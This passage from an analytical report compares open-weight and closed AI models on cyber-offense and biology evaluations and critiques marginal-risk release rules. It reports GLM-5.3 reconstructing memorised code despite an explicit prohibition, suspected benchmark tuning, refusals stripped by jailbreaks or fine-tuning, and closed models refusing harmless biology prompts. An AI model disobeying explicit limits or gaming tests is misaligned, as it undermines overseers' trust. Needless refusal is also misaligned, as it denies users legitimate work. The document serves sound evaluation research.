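That was probably right for this model, which came last on all three of SecureBio's tests in the table. But much stronger models would also have passed the comparison. A model could have scored 40% on the virology test, almost twice the experts' average, and still have been no better than gpt-oss.

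OpenAI's worst-case method assumed a skilled attacker with a large budget. Meta instead assumed that anyone misusing its model would not be an expert in developing language models, so it did not test a maliciously fine-tuned version, though it intends to explore this in future. The four models' scores would be a good guide to the worst case only if fine-tuning improved all of them by similar amounts, which Meta did not test.

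Models with equal scores can also differ in how easy they are to use. Qwen3-Coder has 480 billion parameters, fifteen times as many as Code World Model, which means far fewer people have the hardware to run it. Wallace and colleagues list ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their comparison left out. Ease of use also matters for gpt-oss, because the larger version fits on a single high-end processor and the smaller one runs on a machine with 16 gigabytes of memory.

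Meta's framework explicitly relies on comparison with other models. According to Williams and colleagues, a model meets Meta's critical threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not happen without that model. Taken literally, this test has the odd result that if two companies publish equally dangerous models, neither is critical, because either could replace the other. Williams and colleagues say it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

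### Whether anyone assessed the first models

Meta cleared its model by comparing it with gpt-oss and two other models. OpenAI had cleared gpt-oss partly by comparing it with R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. These comparisons can show that any of the models is safe only if someone has assessed at least one of them against a threshold. Otherwise, they can show only that a model is no worse than the rest.

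Nobody appears to have published such an assessment of the three Chinese models. OpenAI ran biology tests on them for comparison with gpt-oss, but did not report whether they crossed the High threshold. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated the models' worst-case capabilities because they did not fine-tune them. In cybersecurity, they compared gpt-oss only with o3. In June 2025, Ho and Berg found no published biology evaluations from the developers DeepSeek and Alibaba. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that both companies released further open models of similar capability within weeks of gpt-oss, again without comparable evaluations.

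Gpt-oss being below High doesn't show that the Chinese models are too, even though they scored about the same. OpenAI cleared gpt-oss after fine-tuning it, which had raised its scores substantially on many of the biology tests. The Chinese models came close to those scores without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning might have raised their scores less, because some of gpt-oss's gain came from removing refusals, which OpenAI got around in the Chinese models with jailbreaks. But they could still have ended up above gpt-oss, and perhaps above o3.

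The comparisons do have one anchor, OpenAI's judgement that o3 and the modified gpt-oss were below High. If that judgement was correct, Code World Model is probably below High too, since it scored well below even the unmodified gpt-oss in biology. But this conclusion depends on criteria that OpenAI has not published. If an open model can be compared only with Kimi K2 or R1-0528, the case that it is below High has even less support.

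### How small steps add up

Suppose a developer is allowed to release any open model that scores no more than 5 points above the best one already available. Models become dangerous at a score of 60, and the best open model now scores 40. Suppose each new release scores 4 points higher than the last, which is about the lead that the modified gpt-oss had over R1-0528 on SecureBio's tests. The other numbers are invented.

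| Release | Score | Gain over the best available model | Gain over the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 | | |
| 1 | 44 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 48 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 52 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 56 | 4 | 16 |
| 5 | 60 | 4 | 20 |

The fifth release reaches the dangerous level, although every developer has kept to the rule. A rule that compared each model with the original would have stopped the second release. Allowing only smaller gains per release does not help, because developers can release models more often. Developers do not need to act in bad faith, either. On the 101 virology questions that Meta used, each model's margin of error was 6 to 8 points, so a developer could honestly describe a 4-point gain as no clear difference.

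The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that increases in risk that are each acceptable can add up to a substantial one over successive releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* traces this problem to companies comparing new models with the most dangerous ones already available instead of with a world before modern AI, and finds that companies are inconsistent about which comparison they use. OpenAI's documents contain both, since High means help beyond the tools of 2021, while the gpt-oss study also used the open models of 2025 as a baseline. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) prefers a comparison with standard tools such as internet search. It rejects comparison with every available model because some poorly safeguarded ones are already widespread and can do significant harm.

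The number of developers matters too. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, points out that if ten companies each add 1% to the risk in a month, the total rises by about 10%. A commenter replied with an example about AI that escapes human control. In the example, three developers each have an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone, and the first to build one has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The overall chance of disaster is 89.28%, but with two developers it would still be 86.4%, so the third adds less than three percentage points.

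The commenter's arithmetic correctly shows that one developer's marginal risk can be much less than its share of the total. But marginal risk is flawed as a rule for everyone, because each of the three developers could truthfully say that it adds less than three points, even though together they would make disaster very likely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* raises a related concern about counting the models that competitors are *expected* to release. Each company could then be reckless because it expects the others to be.

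Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that, under their method, a series of releases could push open models to High or Critical without any one of them being a clear jump. They therefore advise developers of open models to consider absolute risk as well. In the example above, a fixed limit at 60 would stop the fifth release. OpenAI had such a limit for gpt-oss, though it was vague, whereas Meta justified Code World Model almost entirely by comparing it with other open models.

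### What withholding a model would achieve

Defenders of open release can accept this arithmetic and still argue that withholding gpt-oss would have done little good. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking would have remained available, and an attacker who could not get OpenAI's model could have used one of them. The total risk might be too high, but one company holding back does not lower it much if its competitors keep publishing.

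The company would also give up benefits besides the help to safety researchers that Greenblatt valued. Transformer mentions start-ups, teachers and governments that could not otherwise use such tools. Tse and colleagues note that organisations can also keep sensitive data on their own machines and adapt a model to languages that large developers neglect. OpenAI gives the example of medicine, where gpt-oss-120b did nearly as well as o3 on a test of realistic health conversations. Clinics that cannot afford a hosted service, or are not allowed to send patients' data to one, could run the model themselves.

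AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* argues that regulators should permit powerful open models by default, and restrict one only if it poses an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. The article accepts that open models carry particular risks, but objects that arguments for restricting frontier AI often rely on speculation. It calls for regulators to have a minimum level of confidence in the evidence before they act.

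That standard would be hard to meet in biology, where even Anthropic is unsure about its own models. A regulator who waited for firm evidence might get it only after an attack. But restricting models because of doubt alone would give up definite benefits, and might achieve little if developers in other countries kept publishing theirs.

The defenders' argument is strongest for a model that duplicates existing ones. It is much weaker for a company about to publish the first open model to match a safeguarded closed one. Even if the company is right to expect a competitor to publish something similar within months, waiting would give governments and DNA-synthesis companies that time to prepare, and the competitor might decide to wait too.

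## Whether equal benchmark scores mean equal capability

Unless tests can show that two models match, a company can't know that it is about to publish the first open model to match a safeguarded closed one. Government institutes in the United States, Britain and Japan have tested several leading open models, mostly for general ability and cybersecurity. The best open models of 2026 have surpassed Claude Opus 4 in both areas. Whether they match the closed models of 2026 depends heavily on the test.

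### GLM-5.2 against Opus 4.8

When Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, it described the model's coding ability as "roughly positioned between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8" when the models use similar numbers of tokens. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, downloaded the weights and ran its own tests. The table shows some of the percentage scores from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026).

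| Test | Task | Access | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | Public | 91.4 | 90.9 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | Public | 74.5 | 79.5 | 83.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | Public | 75.3 | 87.1 | 89.6 |
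| PortBench | Rewriting programs in another language | Private | 41.7 | 60.7 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive Diamond | Capture-the-flag challenges | Public | 39.3 | 48.4 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | Turning known flaws into working attacks | Public | 21.4 | 38.1 | 57.2 |

GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 are tied on GPQA, where the gap is half a point and each score has a standard error of two points. On PortBench, a private benchmark that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 is 19 points behind, about three times the standard error of the difference. PortBench requires a model to rewrite a command-line program in a different programming language, and CAISI counts how many hidden checks the new version passes.

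Training on public tests can't fully explain the contrast, because GLM-5.2 is 17 points behind on ExploitBench and 12 behind on SWE-Bench Verified, which are both public. It may explain part of it, since the GPQA questions have been online for years and a model may have learned some of the answers, while no developer has seen PortBench.

GPQA's other problem is that all the leading models now score above 90%. Mythos Preview beats GLM-5.2 by only 1.5 points on GPQA, but scores more than two and a half times as high on ExploitBench. Judged by GPQA alone, GLM-5.2 would look about as capable as Mythos Preview, which is far better at attacking software. The tests that separate these models involve long tasks and leave room for a stronger model to score higher.

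CAISI agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open model for coding when it came out. But on PortBench it scored well below even Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. Z.ai's claim may still be accurate for the standard coding tests it had in mind, but it doesn't extend to new work of a similar kind.

### One score from many tests

CAISI also combines its results into a single score, using a method called item response theory that psychologists developed for exams. Each model has one level of ability, θ, and each task has one level of difficulty, δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

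p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

which means that the odds of success, p / (1 − p), are e^(θ − δ). CAISI then rescales ability so that 400 points multiply the odds by ten. Suppose a model solves a task half the time, so that its odds are 1 to 1. A model 400 points stronger has odds of 10 to 1 and solves the task 91% of the time. On a harder task that the weaker model solves one time in ten, the stronger one succeeds 53% of the time. In general, a lead of D points multiplies the odds by 10^(D/400).

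On this scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On CAISI's separate scale for cybersecurity, it was about level with Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

The method assumes that the stronger of two models has the same advantage in odds on every task. This simplification is useful for tracking progress, but it doesn't fit GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 well. Based on their average scores, they have nearly the same odds of answering a GPQA question correctly, but Opus 4.8 has more than twice the odds of reaching a given milestone on ExploitBench. Two models with the same pooled score can therefore differ a lot on the few tasks that matter for a danger threshold. Neither of CAISI's scales includes a test of practical laboratory biology.

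### DeepSeek and Qwen

DeepSeek V4 Pro looks either two or eight months behind the leading closed models, depending on who chose the tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, it was about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. In an evaluation released in May 2026, CAISI found it about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI had committed to its list of tests in advance, so it could not have picked the ones the model did badly on.

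V4 Pro was close to Opus 4.6 in science and slightly ahead in mathematics. It trailed by 16 points on PortBench, 17 on ARC-AGI-2 (a restricted set of abstract puzzles) and 14 on capture-the-flag challenges, though CAISI estimated V4 Pro's capture-the-flag score from a sample of the tasks. The pooled scores were 800 for V4 Pro, 999 for Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for GPT-5.5. By the formula above, Opus 4.6 had about three times V4 Pro's odds of solving a given task, and GPT-5.5 had about fourteen times V4 Pro's odds.

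Still, even by CAISI's lower estimate, V4 Pro has the general ability of GPT-5, which OpenAI had taken the precaution of treating as High in biology.

Government testers have published much less about Alibaba's Qwen models. NIST's listed updates include assessments of GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but none of a Qwen model. CAISI included Qwen3-Next-80B in a 2025 comparison, but only to measure how often its answers agreed with the Chinese Communist Party's talking points. So a claim that a recent Qwen model matches a safeguarded closed one can't be checked against a comparable government test.

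### The lag in cybersecurity

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, found that the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match leading closed models released four to seven months earlier in cybersecurity. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

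The lag depends on the length of the task. UK AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a piece of cryptography, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best models of four months earlier, at every difficulty level. The institute also ran the 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network that Anterola and colleagues want to use as a shared threshold. It would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5.

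*Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the AI security company Irregular, describes the same pattern. GLM-5.2 had about the same technical depth as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 on self-contained tasks, but it completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attack scenarios, on which both closed models did better. It often finished reconnaissance or an early break-in but failed to build on it.

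UK AISI treats its long simulations as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't carry out a long plan. But the long tasks may be the better guide to whether a model crosses a danger threshold. An expert can take over when the model gets stuck, so an open-weight model that matches closed models on short tasks is already useful to an expert. A novice can't take over, and the lower thresholds in biology are about novices and people with basic training.

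The table lists estimates of how far behind these models were. The last row is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI), which used an index of cyber tests.

| Evaluator | Open model | What the tests covered | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
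| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long attack simulations | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
| UK AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Long attack simulations | Below Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
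| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | Not given | 6 to 7 months |

A lag in months shows when an open model caught up with a given closed one, which is enough for comparing it with a reference model. It is a poor measure of how much weaker the open model is than today's best. GLM-5.2 was only four months behind on the short tasks, but in those months Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made some of the largest jumps UK AISI had ever recorded. The institute warned that its figures do not predict whether open models will repeat those jumps.

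It also warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities, because it had tested only cybersecurity. Anyone who added seven months to the release date of Opus 4 and concluded that open models must have been equally dangerous in biology by then would be ignoring that warning.

### Kimi K3: far behind on average, but able to finish

CAISI and UK AISI jointly tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in July 2026, shortly before its weights were due for release. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found the model better than GLM-5.2 but far below the best closed models. In the network attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading US models.

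On ExploitBench, the model receives a faulty version of V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the patch that repairs the fault. It must then build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 24%, while the leading US models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The leading models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 on none.

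These numbers rule out parity with the best closed models, at least under the test conditions. But Kimi K3 completed all 32 steps of the network attack in one of its ten attempts, which is enough to meet the shared minimum that Anterola and colleagues propose. An open model can evidently cross a sensible threshold while still well behind the leading closed models, because those may be far above the threshold.

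One success in ten attempts is a rough measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from less than 1% to more than 40%. If the rate is 10%, an attacker with a private copy would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in 22 attempts. The simulation has no defenders, but in a real network, failed attempts might alert them.

Kimi K3 did much better on general tests. *Import AI 465*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, reports that the model's scores on the usual benchmarks come close to those of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But Clark also found the model brittle, which made him suspect that Moonshot AI had tuned it to those benchmarks. The Decoder instead points to distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. A US government adviser has accused Moonshot AI of doing this with Anthropic's Fable. Since Anthropic's classifiers block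 advanced hacking requests, Fable's answers would teach Kimi K3 a lot about ordinary programming and little about attacks.

That explanation is plausible but unproven, and a gap in hacking skill could have other causes. If it is right, it also weakens the case for inferring a model's biology ability from its general ability, because Anthropic blocks dangerous biology requests too. A model that learned from a safeguarded model's public answers could match it on everything except the subjects the safeguards cover.

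### A low score that came from the test

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported a two-week delay before the release of the weights. Several outside evaluators have since tested the model.

*中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes an October evaluation by Japan's AI Safety Institute. On 2 October, the institute had reported from tests of GLM-5.2 that the ability to write advanced attacks had spread to open models only to a limited extent. It then ran ExploitBench on GLM-5.3 in the same way. GLM-5.3 averaged 0.61 points out of 16, lower than GLM-5.2's 2.80.

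The institute found in the logs that GLM-5.3 had never called the scoring tool on 32 of the 41 tasks, so any attacks it had written there could not earn points. The institute changed three settings for how the test software handled the model's reasoning, such as whether it sent earlier reasoning back to the model at the next step. GLM-5.3's average rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37.

One set of corrections moved GLM-5.3 from far below Claude Opus 4.8, a leading closed model that had scored 5.22, to clearly above it. The institute had reported the 5.22 before the corrections, and nobody knows whether they would have raised Opus 4.8's score too. But CAISI's 38.1% for Opus 4.8 corresponds to about 6.1 points, still well below GLM-5.3's corrected score of 8.34.

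GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage on eight tasks, while Opus 4.8 reached it once. On seven of those eight, GLM-5.3 achieved arbitrary code execution, which Kimi K3 had never done. The institute ran the submitted code to confirm that the attacks worked. These attacks were against V8 alone, and a real browser has further defences, including a sandbox that isolates the code it runs. The flaws were already known, so published attacks on them may have been in GLM-5.3's training data.

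In September, CAISI gave GLM-5.3 about 9.8 points, or about 61% of the maximum, counting the best of three attempts at each task. It had reported 57.2% for Mythos Preview in July, but the two figures are comparable only if Mythos Preview also had three attempts. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that both models are strong at building complete attacks without help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial interest in emphasising the danger of unsafeguarded rivals, but the Japanese result also supports their assessment.

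The evidence is more modest for long attacks. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's thirteen multi-stage scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, and GLM-5.2 had completed none. Irregular saw closed models begin the same progression eight months earlier, with GPT-5.2. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) notes that GLM-5.3 still trails the leading models.

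### How test conditions favour one side or the other

The same GLM-5.2 weights have received at least four different scores on ExploitBench: 17.5% and 21.0% in Japan, 21.4% in CAISI's July report, and 24% in the joint assessment of Kimi K3. CAISI gave its score a standard error of 0.9 points, which covers chance variation but not differences between test set-ups. A gap of a few points between scores from two evaluators is therefore very weak evidence that one model is more capable than the other.

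Benchmark scores can overstate how capable open models are. A developer can publish results from the tests on which its model does well, as DeepSeek did, or suggest settings that favour its model. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for the mathematics tests and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it.

Memorised material can also inflate scores. Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and tested whether GLM-5.3 could find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model used code it had reconstructed from memory, so it could compare the altered program with the original. The memorised code gave the model an early clue in some of these runs and only confirmed what it had already found in others. GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced code from memory even when Irregular explicitly forbade it. Irregular has seen closed models use memorised code too, so this doesn't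 necessarily favour the open model in a comparison. But both kinds of model may be worse at finding flaws in unfamiliar software than their scores suggest.

Other conditions make open models look worse than they are. Most evaluators put little effort into getting the best performance from them. UK AISI did no special tuning and says it probably underestimated the open models slightly. *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap*, by the security researcher Vincenzo Iozzo, reports a larger effect. Open models trailed Anthropic's Opus on harder programs, but most of the gap disappeared with a good harness, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GLM-5.1 matched Opus across the board, although it had the same base model as GLM-5, which did less well.

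Z.ai's model card for *GLM-5.3* suggests how much further training can add. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and Z.ai attributes every improvement to post-training, the later stage of training that teaches a model to use what it has learned. That stage more than doubled the model's score on exploitation tests, so testing GLM-5.2's weights as released does not establish the most it can do. Few outsiders could repeat Z.ai's work, and a test of worst-case fine-tuning, like OpenAI's for gpt-oss, would give a better idea of what they could achieve.

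Limits on tokens are harder to judge. UK AISI stopped each attempt at the network attack after 100 million tokens. An equal limit penalises a model that needs more tokens to reason, and tokens don't cost the same for every model. At the developers' list prices, a full attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one attempt with Opus 4.6, an attacker could make 71 with V4 Pro. The extra attempts wouldn't help if V4 Pro always stalled at the same step, but they could help a lot if it failed mostly by chance. On the short tasks, the comparison gave a similar result when UK AISI raised the limit twentyfold, to 50 million tokens.

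Refusals can distort a comparison in either direction. CAISI ran its capability tests on closed models with the surrounding safeguards switched off. If it had left them on, the closed models would have scored lower and GLM-5.2 would have seemed to catch up. But CAISI left the refusal training in every model, which could lower GLM-5.2's score even though its users can remove that training. In cybersecurity this probably made little difference. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, but on ExploitBench it never refused to develop an attack. DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused UK AISI's tasks, but it complied after a few repeated attempts. The effect could be much larger in biology, where some models refuse more often.

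### Which matches are informative

The question about the decisions of 2025 is whether open models match Opus 4, and CAISI has compared one with it directly. In December 2025, CAISI published results for Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking alongside those for Opus 4:

| Test | Kimi K2 Thinking | Opus 4 | DeepSeek R1-0528 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science questions) | 83.8 | 78.8 | 81.3 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 84.3 | 66.7 | 73.3 |
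| SWE-Bench Verified (software faults) | 56.2 | 66.7 | 44.6 |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | 50.5 | 66.7 | 36.0 |
| Cybench (capture-the-flag) | 40.0 | 46.9 | 35.5 |

Kimi K2 Thinking beat Opus 4 on science questions and mathematics but scored lower on every test that required practical work with software. DeepSeek R1-0528, released in May 2025, the same month as Opus 4, is a stronger example. It also scored higher than Opus 4 on GPQA, but little more than half as much on CVE-Bench. If matching Opus 4 on GPQA were enough for Anthropic's ASL-3 classification to apply, an open model would have qualified within days of Opus 4's release.

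GLM-5.2 has since passed Opus 4 on practical work too. It scored 75.3% on SWE-Bench Verified, nearly nine points more than Opus 4, and roughly matched the much later Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The nine-point gap is approximate because CAISI may have changed its set-up between the two reports, but the general conclusion does not depend on it. UK AISI and Irregular also placed GLM-5.2 near Opus 4.6 on shorter tasks. We can therefore accept that the best open models match Opus 4, the closed model that Anthropic protected, in general ability and cybersecurity.

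Equal scores are most informative when the tasks are long, practical and in the same area as the threshold, and the best models still score well below the maximum. The evaluator should run both models without refusals and make a serious effort to get each one's best performance. It also helps if the tasks are new or private. A tie on a saturated quiz meets none of these conditions, and neither does a developer's claim that its model falls between two of a competitor's.

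An open model's lead on such a test is stronger evidence about its capability than a shortfall of the same size. A few bad settings could explain GLM-5.3's score of 0.61, but no setting could have made failed attacks run. A low score is reassuring only if the evaluator has checked the logs, allowed plenty of tokens and tried further training.

None of this settles whether GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 is as dangerous as Opus 4 in biology. Some of the same abilities, such as keeping a long project going and recovering from mistakes, should help in biology too. But a model trained on little virology would score about as well in programming. NIST is now consulting on draft guidance for evaluating uplift, which tests of general ability do not measure.

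## What biology results show about open models

Anthropic and OpenAI made their 2025 decisions mainly because of biological weapons. In biology, as in programming and hacking, the best open models seem to trail the best closed ones by months, which would put them ahead of the closed models of 2025. But biology has far fewer results than cybersecurity, and many of its results measure whether a model will answer dangerous questions, not whether its answers are right. It is also unclear how much good answers would help an attacker. People with AI do much better on written biology tasks than people without it, but laboratory trials have found no clear benefit.

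### Scores on biology tests

A pre-release version of GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in April 2026. SecureBio reported that this was higher than the score of any other model it had tested or any expert who had taken the test. Those models included leading open ones, so the best of the open models tested must have scored below 52% at the time.

Opus 4 scored only about 35% on the VCT, so an open model could match the closed models of 2025 with a score well below 52%. In Meta's tests, gpt-oss-120b scored about 41% on the questions without images. OpenAI released it less than three months after Opus 4, so open models probably caught up with Opus 4 on the VCT within that time, though the test had little effect on Anthropic's decision.

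VCT scores have risen slowly enough that a model a few months behind scores only a few points lower. The top score rose about 17 points in 19 months, from o3's 43.8% in spring 2025 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% in November 2026, or 0.9 points a month. If open models trail by four to eight months in virology, as they seem to in general ability, the best of them should now score about 54% to 57%. This extrapolation wouldn't hold for a model trained on little virology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* also says closed models lead by about four months, but that appears to be Epoch AI's estimate of general capability, not a result from SecureBio's own biology tests.

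Other comparisons are more direct but harder to interpret. The Next Web reported that SaferAI found a lag of a few months for GLM-5.2, but that figure covers biology and cyberattacks together, so it doesn't show how the model did in biology alone.

The testing company Vals AI counted 74 failed attempts on a biology benchmark for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, 78 for the closed GPT-5.6 Sol, and 56 each for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. If every model made the same number of attempts, Kimi K3 was about level with GPT-5.6 Sol and clearly behind the other two. However, Vals AI counts an attempt as failed if the provider's filters block it, so a closed model may lose points for questions it could have answered. Without those filters, Kimi K3 might look worse by comparison.

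*Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026) describes a September 2026 test in which a researcher asked several models to investigate a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, and a colleague, an expert in the subject, graded the reports. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 85%, Claude Opus 5 scored 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer. One question and one judge can't establish a ranking. Kimi K3 also scored only 75% at "high" effort, the setting used for Opus 5, so its lead may have come from the extra effort. But the example shows that an expert can find an open model's research at least as useful as a leading closed model's.

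SecureBio runs every model on its public dashboard with identical settings, which should avoid the mismatches that distorted some of the cybersecurity comparisons. Refusals are harder to deal with. SecureBio leaves refused questions out of a model's score, which works well when a model refuses few of them, but Opus 4 refused more than half of the questions on SecureBio's molecular biology test and more than 90% of those on its human pathogens test. On the questions it did answer, Opus 4 scored higher than GPT-5.5, which was released almost a year later.

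Opus 4 may have done so well because the questions it answered were easier. Suppose a test has 50 questions that sound harmless and 50 that sound alarming, and two equally capable models would get 80% of the harmless ones and 40% of the alarming ones right. An open model that answers every question scores 60%. A closed model that refuses all the alarming questions scores 80% on the ones it answers, so it appears to be 20 points better. We therefore can't use these two tests to judge whether an open model has caught up with Opus 4. Anthropic could find out by giving the same questions to a version of Opus 4 that does not refuse.

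### Willingness to answer

For *BioTIER*, SecureBio had 15 specialists write 542 prompts about biology. In SecureBio's view, models should refuse 398 of them when an ordinary user asks, and answer the other 144, which are harmless. SecureBio put each prompt to 52 models ten times, without trying to get around their safeguards. The table shows how often some of the models refused the 398 prompts.

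| Model | Weights | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Closed | 96.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | Just above 90% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 73.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 47.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 33.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Open | Below 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Closed | 28.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | About 9 to 12% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Open | 5.6% |

Every open model refused fewer than half of the prompts, but Sonnet 4, a closed model, refused less often than the open model GLM-5.2. Anthropic released Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 on the same day, and their refusal rates differ so much because Anthropic gave Opus 4 the ASL-3 protections and decided Sonnet 4 didn't need them. A refusal rate therefore reflects the developer's decisions about a model and is a poor guide to what the model knows.

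A model's refusal rate can also change from week to week when the developer runs the service. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate rose from 45.5% of the prompts to 73.5% by July 2026, after Google began blocking requests before they reached the model. GPT-5.5's rate fell from 67.2% to 52.3% over the same period.

Someone looking for answers would rarely need to try more than one model. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 prompts, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. SecureBio concludes that strict safeguards on closed models "offer little practical security" if people can freely download open models that are both permissive and highly capable. The models are clearly permissive, but *BioTIER* can't show that they are capable, because SecureBio counted any substantive answer, even a partial one, without checking whether it was right. Many of DeepSeek-V3.1's answers may have been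 wrong in ways that would mislead an attacker.

The US government's biology test of GLM-5.2 has the same limitation. CAISI graded whether a model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answer was correct. It found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive questions than those of comparable US models. CAISI's September assessment of GLM-5.3 was about cybersecurity, as Fasano and colleagues note, and so was the joint UK AISI and CAISI assessment of Kimi K3. None of these three assessments shows whether an open model is above or below a biology threshold. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary review of new models also deals with cyber risk and apparently does not cover open models so far.

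Refusals by closed models only roughly measure the help they withhold. *BioTIER* shows that Opus 4.7 refused about a fifth of the harmless prompts, mostly ones that bordered on dangerous topics. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026) traces most refusals in a similar test to the providers' filters, which seemed to react to alarming wording rather than the task's actual risk. Some refusals also give away part of the answer. When SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 for help with a protein-design workflow that could be misused, the model often declined but suggested a safer alternative that contained much of what SecureBio had asked for. On one task, it earned points even though it declined in every run.

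### What people achieve with a model

A correct answer is dangerous only if someone can use it. In its *2025 in Review*, SecureBio said it still hoped to better understand how advances in AI translate into actual risk. Controlled trials come closest to measuring this.

The largest laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026), used AI models from mid-2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI or with only the internet on a series of practical tasks that stood in for work with viruses. They registered their plan in advance, and the investigators did not know who had used AI.

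AI had no statistically significant overall benefit. Most people in both groups failed to complete the whole series, which made a difference hard to detect. Across the individual tasks, people with AI were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced their chances by about a quarter or more than doubled them. People with AI also seemed to get further through the intermediate steps.

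This trial is especially relevant to the decisions of 2025 because Opus 4 and o3 are from the same generation as the models it tested. Its best estimate is that those models helped novices modestly in the laboratory. An open model that only matches Opus 4 would probably help them about as much. The trial is weaker evidence about GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, which are considerably more capable than Opus 4 in the areas that governments have tested.

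Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) ran a much smaller trial, reported in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. Ten novices attempted a standard procedure with harmless bacteria, some with AI and some without. Those with AI did slightly better, but with only ten people, the effect would have had to be very large to be convincing. In both trials, wrong answers from the AI sometimes held participants back, and many participants lacked the practical skill to act on correct ones.

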